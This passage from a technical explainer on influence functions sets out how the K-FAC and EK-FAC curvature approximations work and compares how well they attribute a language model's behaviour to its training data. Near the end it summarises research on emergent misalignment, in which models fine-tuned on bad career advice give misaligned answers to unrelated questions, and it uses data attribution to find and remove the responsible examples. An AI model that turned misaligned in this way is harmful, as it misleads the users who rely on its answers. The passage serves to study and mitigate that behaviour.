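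The methods can also disagree about whether an example helped. For a query image of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to Bayesian influence and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail, because oranges help a model recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. Damping could produce the same pattern. Their settings for this classifier correspond to $\lambda=100$, and heavy damping brings a score closer to a plain dot product, in which broad features shared by the two fruits can outweigh finer differences. Kreer and colleagues propose varying the sampling settings to find out. If changing $\gamma$ alone changed the sign for the oranges, the disagreement would be about the geometry, since the network and its training data would stay the same.

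## How do K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate curvature, and what do they discard?

The formulas for influence scores invert the Gauss-Newton matrix, but in most networks this matrix is too large even to store. In *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) trained an eight-layer network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. One layer connects 1000 units to 500 others, so it has half a million weights, not counting biases. The Gauss-Newton matrix for this layer alone has a row and a column for each weight, or 250 billion entries. Inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of $10^{17}$ operations.

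Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). It replaces this matrix with two small ones, one for the layer's 1000 inputs and one for its 500 outputs. EK-FAC adds one number per weight.

| Stored for this layer | Numbers | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 0.5 million | 2 megabytes |
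| Full Gauss-Newton matrix | 250 billion | 1 terabyte |
| K-FAC | 1.25 million | 5 megabytes |
| EK-FAC | 1.75 million | 7 megabytes |

For a layer with $m$ inputs and $p$ outputs, EK-FAC takes $m/p+p/m+1$ times as much memory as the weights. The factor is 3.5 when one of $m$ and $p$ is twice the other, and 5.25 for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, a common shape in language models.

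Three approximations lead from the Hessian to K-FAC.

### Dropping the network's own curvature

The first approximation replaces the Hessian $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. This discards the residual, and with it any negative curvature. The residual is zero if the network fits every training example perfectly or if its outputs are linear in its weights.

Networks built from linear layers and ReLU activations lose less than one might expect. With all other layers held fixed, their outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. As Hong and colleagues point out, the residual therefore has no entries that link two weights in the same layer. Take the two-layer network with one weight per layer, at the setting $(1,1)$, with one training example that has input 1 and squared-error loss. If the output is too high by $e$, then

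$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1+e\\1+e&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $e=0.5$, the Hessian has eigenvalues $2.5$ and $-0.5$, while $G$ has $2$ and $0$. The two matrices differ only in the entries that link the layers, and the next approximation removes those entries.

### Dropping the links between layers

Let $J_{i,l}$ be the columns of $J_i$ that belong to the weights of layer $l$. The part of $G$ that links layers $l$ and $k$ is

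$$G_{lk}=\frac1N\sum_i J_{i,l}^\top A_i J_{i,k}.$$

The block-diagonal approximation keeps the blocks with $l=k$ and sets the others to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. It discards information about how much changes in two different layers reinforce or cancel each other's effects on the outputs.

In the two-weight network, the block-diagonal approximation replaces $G$ with the identity matrix. The change $(1,-1)$, which points along the rescaling curve, has length zero under $G$ but a squared length of 2 under the identity. The approximation therefore treats a function-preserving change that trades scale between two layers as a change in behavior.

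Hong and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that, in networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the links shrink relative to the blocks as the number of classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens, but the results don't cover deep or trained networks.

Martens and Grosse defend the approximation by examining the inverse Fisher matrix, which scores use. Each row of the inverse is proportional to the coefficients of the best linear prediction of one weight's gradient from all the others. The most useful predictors are probably in the same layer or a neighboring one. In a small digit classifier, the large entries of the inverse were concentrated within layers and between neighboring ones, although those of the Fisher matrix were not. But they added damping before inverting, which also strengthens the diagonal. They developed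 a second version of K-FAC that keeps the links between neighboring layers in the inverse, but influence functions normally use the simpler version.

With a separate block for each layer, an influence score is a sum of one term per layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses these terms to study which layers carry an example's influence. This split is partly a product of the approximation, because the full matrix would also add terms for pairs of layers. The paper computes influence only through the multilayer perceptron weights and holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect an example has through those weights.

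### Separating activations from gradients

The final approximation applies within a layer. Suppose the layer receives activations $z$ and multiplies them by its weight matrix $W$. Let $h$ be the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs $Wz$, for a label sampled from the model. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the matrix $hz^\top$, in which every entry is one activation times one output gradient. Written as a single long vector, it is $z\otimes h$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first array with that entry times the whole second array. The exact block and its K-FAC approximation are

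$$G_{ll}=\mathbb E\big[zz^\top\otimes hh^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[zz^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[hh^\top\big]=Z\otimes S .$$

The inverse of $Z\otimes S$ is $Z^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so computing it only requires inverting the two small matrices. If $V$ is a gradient in the shape of the weight matrix, multiplying it by the inverse gives $S^{-1}VZ^{-1}$.

If the query and the training example each use the layer once, K-FAC's undamped score for that layer is a product of two similarities:

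$$\big(z_q^\top Z^{-1}z_g\big)\,\big(h_q^\top S^{-1}h_g\big),$$

where the subscripts $q$ and $g$ mark the query and the training example. The score is large only if the layer receives similar activations in both cases and both call for similar changes to its outputs.

K-FAC discards information about which activations occur together with which output gradients. The approximation is exact if products of activations are statistically independent of products of output gradients. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) uses two cases where K-FAC is exact to test software. One is a dataset with a single example. The other is a network of linear layers trained with squared error, where the output gradients in the calculation do not depend on the input.

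Martens and Grosse show that the approximation error depends only on third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure interactions among three or four variables that pairs of them don't explain. These cumulants are zero if activations and gradients jointly follow a normal distribution. They think the approximation is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions, but it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix in their digit classifier.

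With sampled labels, $z$ and $h$ are uncorrelated because $h$ averages to zero for any given input. Their sizes can still be related. For example, a unit may be most active on inputs where the model is confident and the gradients are small.

### The EK-FAC algorithm

Suppose $u$ is an eigenvector of $Z$ and $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$. Then $u\otimes v$ is an eigenvector of $Z\otimes S$, and its eigenvalue is the product of the two separate eigenvalues. K-FAC therefore estimates the average squared gradient along this direction as

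$$\mathbb E\big[(u^\top z)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[(v^\top h)^2\big],\qquad\text{while the true value is}\qquad \mathbb E\big[(u^\top z)^2(v^\top h)^2\big].$$

EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced to speed up training, keeps the directions and measures the true value. To use it for influence scores, one carries out these steps for each layer:

1. Run the model on a sample of training inputs, draw labels from its predictions, compute the gradients, and average $zz^\top$ and $hh^\top$ to get $Z$ and $S$.
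2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, and put them in the columns of $U_Z$ and $U_S$.
3. Compute a fresh set of gradients $V$ with sampled labels, rotate each one to $U_S^\top VU_Z$, and average the square of every entry. This gives a table $\Lambda$ with one number per weight.
4. Add the damping $\lambda$ to every number in $\Lambda$.
5. Rotate the query's gradient in the same way, divide it entry by entry by $\Lambda+\lambda$, and rotate it back.

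The layer's contribution to the score is the dot product of the result with a training example's gradient. The first three steps run once per model, and the last runs once per query.

Damping is harder to combine with K-FAC's simple inverse. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out that adding a multiple of the identity to $Z\otimes S$ breaks the Kronecker structure. One alternative is to add $\gamma I$ to each small matrix, which gives

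$$(Z+\gamma I)\otimes(S+\gamma I)=Z\otimes S+\gamma\,(Z\otimes I+I\otimes S)+\gamma^2I .$$

The middle term makes this a different metric from $Z\otimes S+\lambda I$, so two implementations of "damped K-FAC" can give different scores even with the same data, $Z$ and $S$.

### When the eigenvalues are wrong

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. On 90 percent of examples, only the first input is active and only the first output has a gradient, so $z=(1,0)$ and $h=(\pm1,0)$, with each sign equally likely. On the other 10 percent, $z=(0,1)$ and $h=(0,\pm1)$. Both covariance matrices are then $\mathrm{diag}(0.9,0.1)$, and the product directions are the four individual weights.

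| Weight | True average squared gradient | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| First input to second output | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Second input to first output | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Second input to second output | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

K-FAC assigns curvature to two weights that never receive a gradient and gives the weight used by the rare examples a tenth of its true curvature. Influence scores divide by curvature, so this underestimate exaggerates the influence of rare examples. Suppose a query's gradient is 1 on the common weight and 0.05 on the rare one, and a common and a rare training example each have a gradient of 1 on their own weight. With $\lambda=0.01$, EK-FAC gives the correct damped scores, 1.10 for the common example and 0.45 for the rare one. K-FAC gives 1.22 and 2.50, wrongly ranking the rare example higher.

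George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's numbers minimize the Frobenius norm of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for its chosen directions. Rotating $G_{ll}$ into the product directions doesn't change this norm, and the best a diagonal approximation can do there is match the diagonal of the rotated block, which EK-FAC does. K-FAC uses the same directions, so EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC in this norm. George and colleagues add that a closer matrix doesn't guarantee a closer inverse. The guarantee also relies on Euclidean geometry, because the Frobenius norm measures entries in the units in which the weights are stored.

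In a language model, a layer processes every token of a sequence, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. The average square of the sum over $T$ tokens is $T$ times that of one token if the tokens' gradients are independent, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* suggests that gradients related to grammar may be closer to independent, while those related to a text's topic may be correlated over long stretches. It therefore treats tokens as independent when finding the directions, but uses the summed gradients in step 3.

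EK-FAC corrects the scale along each direction but can't restore correlations between directions. Suppose every sequence has one token with $z=(2,0)$ and $h=\pm(2,0)$, and another with $z=(0,1)$ and $h=\pm(0,1)$, with the same sign for both tokens. The summed gradient is then $\pm4$ on one weight and $\pm1$ on another, again with matching signs. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 4 has no net effect on any sequence, so the true squared length of this change is zero. EK-FAC uses only the average squared gradients, 16 and 1, so it gives the change a squared length of $16\cdot1^2+1\cdot4^2=32$.

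### Which changes of coordinates leave the scores the same?

Suppose one replaces a layer's activations $z$ with $\Omega z$, for an invertible matrix $\Omega$, and adjusts the layer's weights to cancel the change. The activation matrix becomes $\Omega Z\Omega^\top$, and the activation part of K-FAC's undamped score is

$$(\Omega z_q)^\top(\Omega Z\Omega^\top)^{-1}(\Omega z_g)=z_q^\top Z^{-1}z_g ,$$

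exactly as before. The same argument works for the layer's outputs. Martens and Grosse prove the corresponding result for training. Without damping, K-FAC produces the same sequence of functions after any such change, provided that the starting function and the learning rates are also the same. Shifts are included too, because one can treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. K-FAC is therefore unaffected by standardizing the inputs, or by switching from logistic to tanh activations, since $\tanh(x)=2\sigma(2x)-1$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

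*A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (Luk and Grosse, 2018) explains why this works by constructing K-FAC without choosing coordinates, as an exact metric instead of an approximation to the Fisher metric. The construction uses the fact that a layer's weights map one space of activations to another, so it covers only coordinate changes that respect this structure. For example, arbitrarily rearranging the entries of a weight matrix can change K-FAC's result but not that of the full Fisher matrix.

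The formulas also imply that undamped K-FAC scores don't change under two of the symmetries described earlier, rescaling ReLU units and exchanging an invertible matrix between query and key weights. This is because both symmetries apply an invertible linear map to each layer's activations or outputs.

The following result for EK-FAC is derived from the formulas above and is not a theorem from these papers. EK-FAC measures gradients along the eigenvectors $u$ of $Z$. If $\Omega$ is a rotation, the new eigenvectors are $\Omega u$, and $(\Omega u)^\top\Omega z=u^\top z$, so the measured values and the scores stay the same. For any other $\Omega$, measuring $u^\top z$ in the new coordinates requires the vector $\Omega^{-\top}u$. These vectors are generally not perpendicular, so they can't all be the eigenvectors that the algorithm finds. EK-FAC then measures different directions and discards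 different correlations between them. Exceptions include multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows the effect. Half of the examples have activations $(2,1)$ and an average squared output gradient of 1. The other half have activations $(2,-1)$ and an average squared output gradient of 3. The exact block is

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

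K-FAC and EK-FAC both give $\mathrm{diag}(8,2)$. If we replace the activations with $z_1+2z_2$ and $\tfrac12z_1-z_2$, $(2,1)$ becomes $(4,0)$ and $(2,-1)$ becomes $(0,2)$. The exact block is then $\mathrm{diag}(8,6)$. EK-FAC matches it, but K-FAC gives $\mathrm{diag}(16,4)$. The table shows the undamped score of a training example on a query when both have the same activations and an output gradient of 1.

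| Original activations | Exact block | K-FAC, either coordinates | EK-FAC, original coordinates | EK-FAC, new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(2,-1)$ | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

K-FAC gives the same wrong answer in both coordinate systems, while EK-FAC is right in one and wrong in the other. Accuracy and invariance are therefore separate properties, and improving one can reduce the other. In practice the two methods differ less in invariance than the theory suggests, because people almost always add a damping term $\lambda I$, which generally leaves both methods invariant only under rotations and reflections.

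### Other matrices in use

The alternative that needs the least computation is the plain dot product, with $M=I$. Another group of methods first shortens the gradients, so that their full covariance matrix is small enough to invert. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats a trained classifier as a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of its output. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it, uses the covariance of the shortened gradients as $M$, and averages the scores over several trained models. LoGra (2024) shortens a layer's activations and output gradients separately, so it never builds the full gradient. TrackStar (2024) rescales gradients by an optimizer's estimate of their typical size before shortening them, and divides each corrected gradient by its length so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. A random projection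 approximately preserves Euclidean inner products, so the units of the weights help determine which parts of a gradient it preserves.

Iterative solvers avoid storing any matrix, because multiplying $G$ by a vector takes only a few passes through the network. LiSSA starts from $r_0=q$ and repeats

$$r_j=q+\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

with a small step size $\alpha$ and with $G$ estimated on a new batch of examples each time. Apart from the noise from the batches, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$. If $G+\lambda I$ is just the number 4, with $q=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the successive values are 0.1, 0.16, 0.196 and so on toward 0.25. Directions with little curvature converge slowly, and a large network can need thousands of repetitions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, speed this up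 with a method they call ASTRA. If $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation, then with a step size of 1 and equal damping, each repetition is

$$r_{j+1}=r_j-(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)\,r_j-q\big].$$

When ASTRA starts from zero, its first iteration gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later iterations, typically a few hundred, correct it. The corrections stop only when $(G+\lambda I)\,r=q$. EK-FAC therefore affects how quickly ASTRA converges but not the answer it approaches, which includes the links between layers that K-FAC and EK-FAC discard.

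## How much do data attributions change with the curvature approximation?

K-FAC and EK-FAC discard much of the information in the full Gauss-Newton matrix. For attribution, this loss matters only if it makes the ranking of training examples worse. Researchers can test this on small models by retraining them.

### Testing attributions by retraining

The most common test is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK. Let $s_m$ be the score that a method gives training example $m$ for some query. Computing the LDS takes four steps:

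1. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ of the training data, for example random halves.
2. Train new models on each subset, with several random seeds if possible, and average their results on the query. Call this average $r_j$.
3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, $p_j=\sum_{m\in S_j}s_m$.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the $p_j$ and the $r_j$, and average it over many queries.

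Suppose four training examples improve the result on a query by 4, 2, 1 and 0, and these effects add up. The six possible pairs then improve it by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A method that gives the right scores has an LDS of 1, and so does one that multiplies them all by ten, because only the order of the pairs counts. Swapping the scores of the two most influential examples lowers the LDS to 0.54, while swapping those of the two least influential lowers it to 0.89.

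Scores from different studies are hard to compare. If a study trains only one model on each subset, random differences between runs lower the LDS of every method. Removing half the data is also a much larger change than the tiny reweighting that influence functions describe, so the test relies on the effects of single examples roughly adding up.

### Small networks with an exact Hessian

Hong and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 90 percent of a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting they retrained about 5,000 models, using 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the training data. Because the networks had tanh activations, the residual also had nonzero entries within each layer, unlike in ReLU networks.

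They computed influence scores with five matrices, each a coarser approximation than the one before: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, its separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The LDS generally fell in that order, although the first two were close in many settings. They also measured how far each approximation $\hat H$ was from the Hessian, using

$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v-v\|^2}{\|v\|^2},$$

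averaged over the gradients $v$ of the training examples. The table divides the total change between the Hessian and K-FAC into steps, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs (%) | LDS drop, 10 epochs (%) | Error, 100 epochs (%) | LDS drop, 100 epochs (%) | Error, 1,000 epochs (%) | LDS drop, 1,000 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
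| Dropping links between layers | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

Each column adds up to 100, so these are shares of a total, not percentage points of LDS. The totals differ between columns. The five methods' scores drew closer together as training went on, so a 47 percent share at 1,000 epochs may be a smaller loss than a 13 percent share at 10 epochs. The negative entry means EK-FAC did slightly better than the layer blocks it approximates.

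After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5 percent of the error but about 72 percent of the drop in LDS. The error formula may explain part of this mismatch. Suppose both matrices have the same eigenvector $v$, with true curvature $h$ and estimated curvature $\hat h$. The error along $v$ is $(h/\hat h-1)^2$, which is 81 if the estimate is ten times too small but only 4 if it has the right size and the wrong sign. Yet a wrong sign reverses the contribution along $v$, which can damage a ranking more than exaggerating that contribution would. Early in training the Hessian can have many negative eigenvalues, which the Gauss-Newton matrix can't reproduce.

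In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality to K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused more than half of the error in five of the eight settings they tested, but only 18 to 46 percent of the drop in LDS across all eight.

The approximations were worse in deeper networks, where the links between layers made up a larger part of the Gauss-Newton matrix and K-FAC's and EK-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well. Ignoring these links caused 9 percent of the drop in LDS with one layer and 26 percent with eight. Width affected the approximations less than depth did.

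These measurements depend on coordinates in two ways. The error is a ratio of Euclidean gradient lengths, so changing the units can change the shares of error. The scores also depend on the units, because Hong and colleagues used a fixed eigenvalue cutoff of 0.0001 instead of damping.

The cutoff may also affect the five matrices differently. K-FAC can assign curvature to weights that never receive a gradient, so a direction along those weights could pass the cutoff under K-FAC but not under EK-FAC. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff, and they list its effect as an open question.

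Even so, influence functions did better in the study than in Bae and colleagues' leave-one-out tests. One likely reason is that removing half the data produces larger effects, and averaging over 50 seeds reduces the noise.

### Solving for the influence score more accurately

In networks of more realistic size, Wang and colleagues found large gains from ASTRA, their method of correcting the EK-FAC answer step by step.

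Influence scores from ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over several trained models. The biggest improvement over EK-FAC was in a convolutional network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Averaging typically added about 0.1 elsewhere, so it probably doesn't explain most of this gap.

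A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum over positions, and EK-FAC can lose the correlations between them. Averaging over models also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. This may be because EK-FAC makes similar errors in every model, and averaging removes only errors that vary between models.

Wang and colleagues also split the solution into high-curvature and low-curvature parts, and found that good influence scores need the low-curvature parts. Damping changes those parts most, so the scores depend on the damping strength $\lambda$ and on the units of the weights even when the solver is exact.

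### What EK-FAC found in large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential training text often shared words with the query in small models, but was more often related by theme in larger ones. The paper also reports a limit to this generalization, as influence fell to nearly zero when the order of key phrases was reversed.

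Nobody can retrain a model of that size hundreds of times, so the paper validated EK-FAC on much smaller ones. On these, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, the slower iterative method, and more accurate than plain dot products between gradients. The paper measured accuracy against the PBRF, which describes an adjustment of the finished weights instead of a retrained model.

The finding about themes therefore rests on one curvature approximation. Larger language models usually have more layers, and Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC became less accurate with depth. Some of the difference between small and large models could therefore come from EK-FAC being less accurate for the large ones. Similar results from another method would make this explanation less likely.

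### Removing grammar and facts from the training data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested attribution methods on language models they trained from scratch. They trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contain a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Removing the sentences as a group caused the second model's errors on these queries, so a good attribution method should rank many of those sentences highly.

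Their models had the GPT-2 architecture and up to 356 million weights, and the largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical tests each compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
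- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on negative polarity from 86 to 54 percent, and on reflexives from 75 to 50 percent, which is chance.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million sampled training sentences with three methods. GradSim compares gradients without a curvature matrix, so it uses the identity metric. TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher matrix, and K-FAC approximates the true Fisher matrix. For all three methods, they reduced the gradients' dimension by random projection and divided the score by the gradients' lengths. To isolate the grammatical property, they subtracted each training sentence's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one.

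The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the target property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Queries | GradSim (%) | TrackStar (%) | K-FAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

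K-FAC was best on all four properties, averaging 54.3 percent, while GradSim averaged 40.1 percent and TrackStar 39.6 percent. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but on word order it found more than twice as many target sentences as TrackStar. So attribution with an unsuitable curvature matrix may work no better than attribution without one.

For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, TrackStar was best and K-FAC was close behind, but no method did well. For a model trained on openly licensed text, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and for one trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 percent did.

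TrackStar's uneven results may come from its matrix, which mixes the covariance of the training gradients with that of the query gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues followed this usual recipe and chose the mixture to suppress 1,000 directions that are especially prominent in the queries. Fact queries share templates such as "The capital of X is Y", so suppressing the template could help isolate the fact. But queries about word order share the construction under study, so the same step could suppress the property the method is supposed to find. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why TrackStar beat GradSim on the other three grammatical tests.

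The choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC hardly mattered. In a smaller test, their scores for sentences with the target property had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. When each method used its better damping value, the average share of target sentences was 56.1 percent for EK-FAC and 55.9 percent for K-FAC.

Hong and colleagues found that the same step had a much larger effect in their small networks, but they used no damping. Sindlinger and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. Suppose the average eigenvalue is 0.25, and K-FAC estimates an eigenvalue of 0.1 as 0.01. Without damping, K-FAC exaggerates that direction's contribution to the score by a factor of 10. Adding damping of 0.025 to both eigenvalues reduces the factor to $0.125/0.035$, or about 3.6. Strong damping thus hides some of the difference between the two methods and makes both more Euclidean.

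Replacing each corrected query gradient with a simpler, low-rank matrix to save time changed the scores far more. The resulting scores for the target sentences had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC. But the share of target sentences in the top ten was at most 6 points below the best version's, because this measure counts all target sentences as equally good. Sindlinger and colleagues ran this comparison on only 16 query pairs per property, so the results are rough at best.

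The share of target sentences is also an imperfect measure of accuracy because a sentence without the target property can still help the model learn it. Many of the non-target sentences K-FAC ranked highly contained related constructions, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive query. Conversely, BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, scored 100 percent on reflexives by matching words. A method could therefore describe the model's learning more accurately and still get a lower score.

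Sindlinger and colleagues also used a single random seed for each model, and their automatic filters were imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the word-order filter found 62 percent of the relevant sentences. K-FAC's lead on all four tests is encouraging but needs to be replicated on other runs.

### Results from fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a model takes much less computation than training one from scratch, so researchers can repeat it many times. In *Bergson*, a paper describing a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. Averaged over 50 queries, the LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. MAGIC and SOURCE follow the training run, while the other two use only the finished model.

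EK-FAC's lead over TrackStar doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature matrix, because TrackStar shortened its gradients and EK-FAC didn't. That lead is also small compared with MAGIC's lead over EK-FAC. In this test, using information about how training unfolded improved attributions much more than choosing EK-FAC over TrackStar did.

*dattri-LLM* reports a similar comparison on three models. Each model trained on 512 short sequences of Wikipedia text, in 16 updates with AdamW. For each of 50 sequences, a second run repeated the training exactly but left that sequence out. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the resulting changes in loss, averaged over 64 held-out passages. These changes in loss come from removing single examples from one particular run, so the correlations aren't comparable with an LDS.

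| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled weights | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, shortened gradients | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

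A dash means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed. AdamW-influence follows the effect of an example through the later updates, including AdamW's scaling of the gradients. Its second row uses ten random samples of 8,192 weights from each layer. Even this reduced version was clearly better than EK-FAC on all three models.

The result fits the formulas for short training runs, in which an example's effect depends mostly on the optimizer's scaling. But SOURCE, which follows the training run, was more accurate than EK-FAC on GPT-2 and less accurate on Qwen2.5.

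The comparison has no row for plain gradient similarity, so it doesn't show how much EK-FAC gained from curvature. *dattri-LLM* does include plain dot products in an illustration with Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. The query was a sentence about Michael Jordan's high school that the model had to complete with the city, "Wilmington", and the training paragraph contained that fact. With dot products, the word "in" had the largest score, and much of the paragraph contributed. With K-FAC and EK-FAC, the first part of "Wilmington" had the largest score, and the text after the school's name contributed almost nothing. Common words like "in" probably produce gradients in directions that much other text also constrains, so dividing by curvature reduces their scores.

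In two lines of evidence, though, curvature made little difference. First, Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC was only slightly better than plain dot products on a small fine-tuned language model.

The second comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), traced this behavior to particular training examples. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the identity matrix and EK-FAC often performed equally well there. Quirke and colleagues report that removing the examples identified by data attribution reduced misalignment at least as much as using WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

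Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more directly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another model then classified about 45 percent of OLMo's answers to 44 general questions as misaligned. The researchers computed the query gradient by combining the gradients of OLMo's answers, giving opposite signs to answers that were better and worse than average for the same question.

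They then removed a fifth of the training examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 different combinations of starting weights and data order. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. On this and two other sets of bad advice, the gap between removing the most and least influential fifths was only slightly larger with EK-FAC than with the cosine similarity of gradients. Paulo and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity, which is much faster to compute, for their tests on ten other models.

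### Why do some tests favor curvature and others not?

One possible reason is normalization. Cosine similarity divides the score by the lengths of the two gradients. With a metric $M$, the normalized score is

$$\frac{q^\top M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{q^\top M^{-1}q}\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}} .$$

In the two-weight example, plain dot products gave training examples A and B scores of 2 and 1, while the Hessian gave 0.5 and 1. After normalization, the identity metric gives both examples 0.71, and the Hessian gives them 0.45 and 0.89. Under the identity metric, normalization removes A's lead without using curvature. This happens because A's gradient is large and lies in a direction of high curvature, so dividing by its length has some of the same effect as dividing by the curvature.

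Normalization may narrow the gap between cosine similarity and EK-FAC in Paulo and colleagues' tests. It can't explain the whole disagreement between the two studies, because Sindlinger and colleagues also normalized all their scores and still found a clear advantage for K-FAC. A normalized score also no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. An example with a tiny gradient can score as high as one that changed the model much more. In the tests on facts, 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

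Shortening the gradients could also hide differences between methods. Paulo and colleagues randomly projected the gradients to 256 dimensions per weight matrix, which may blur the low-curvature directions that Wang and colleagues found important. In the *dattri-LLM* tests, shortening raised EK-FAC's correlation by 0.04 on GPT-2 and lowered it by 0.10 on OLMo-3. These changes are as large as some of the differences between methods. But Sindlinger and colleagues also shortened the gradients, to 4,096 dimensions per matrix, so the use of projection alone doesn't distinguish the studies that found an advantage from those that didn't.

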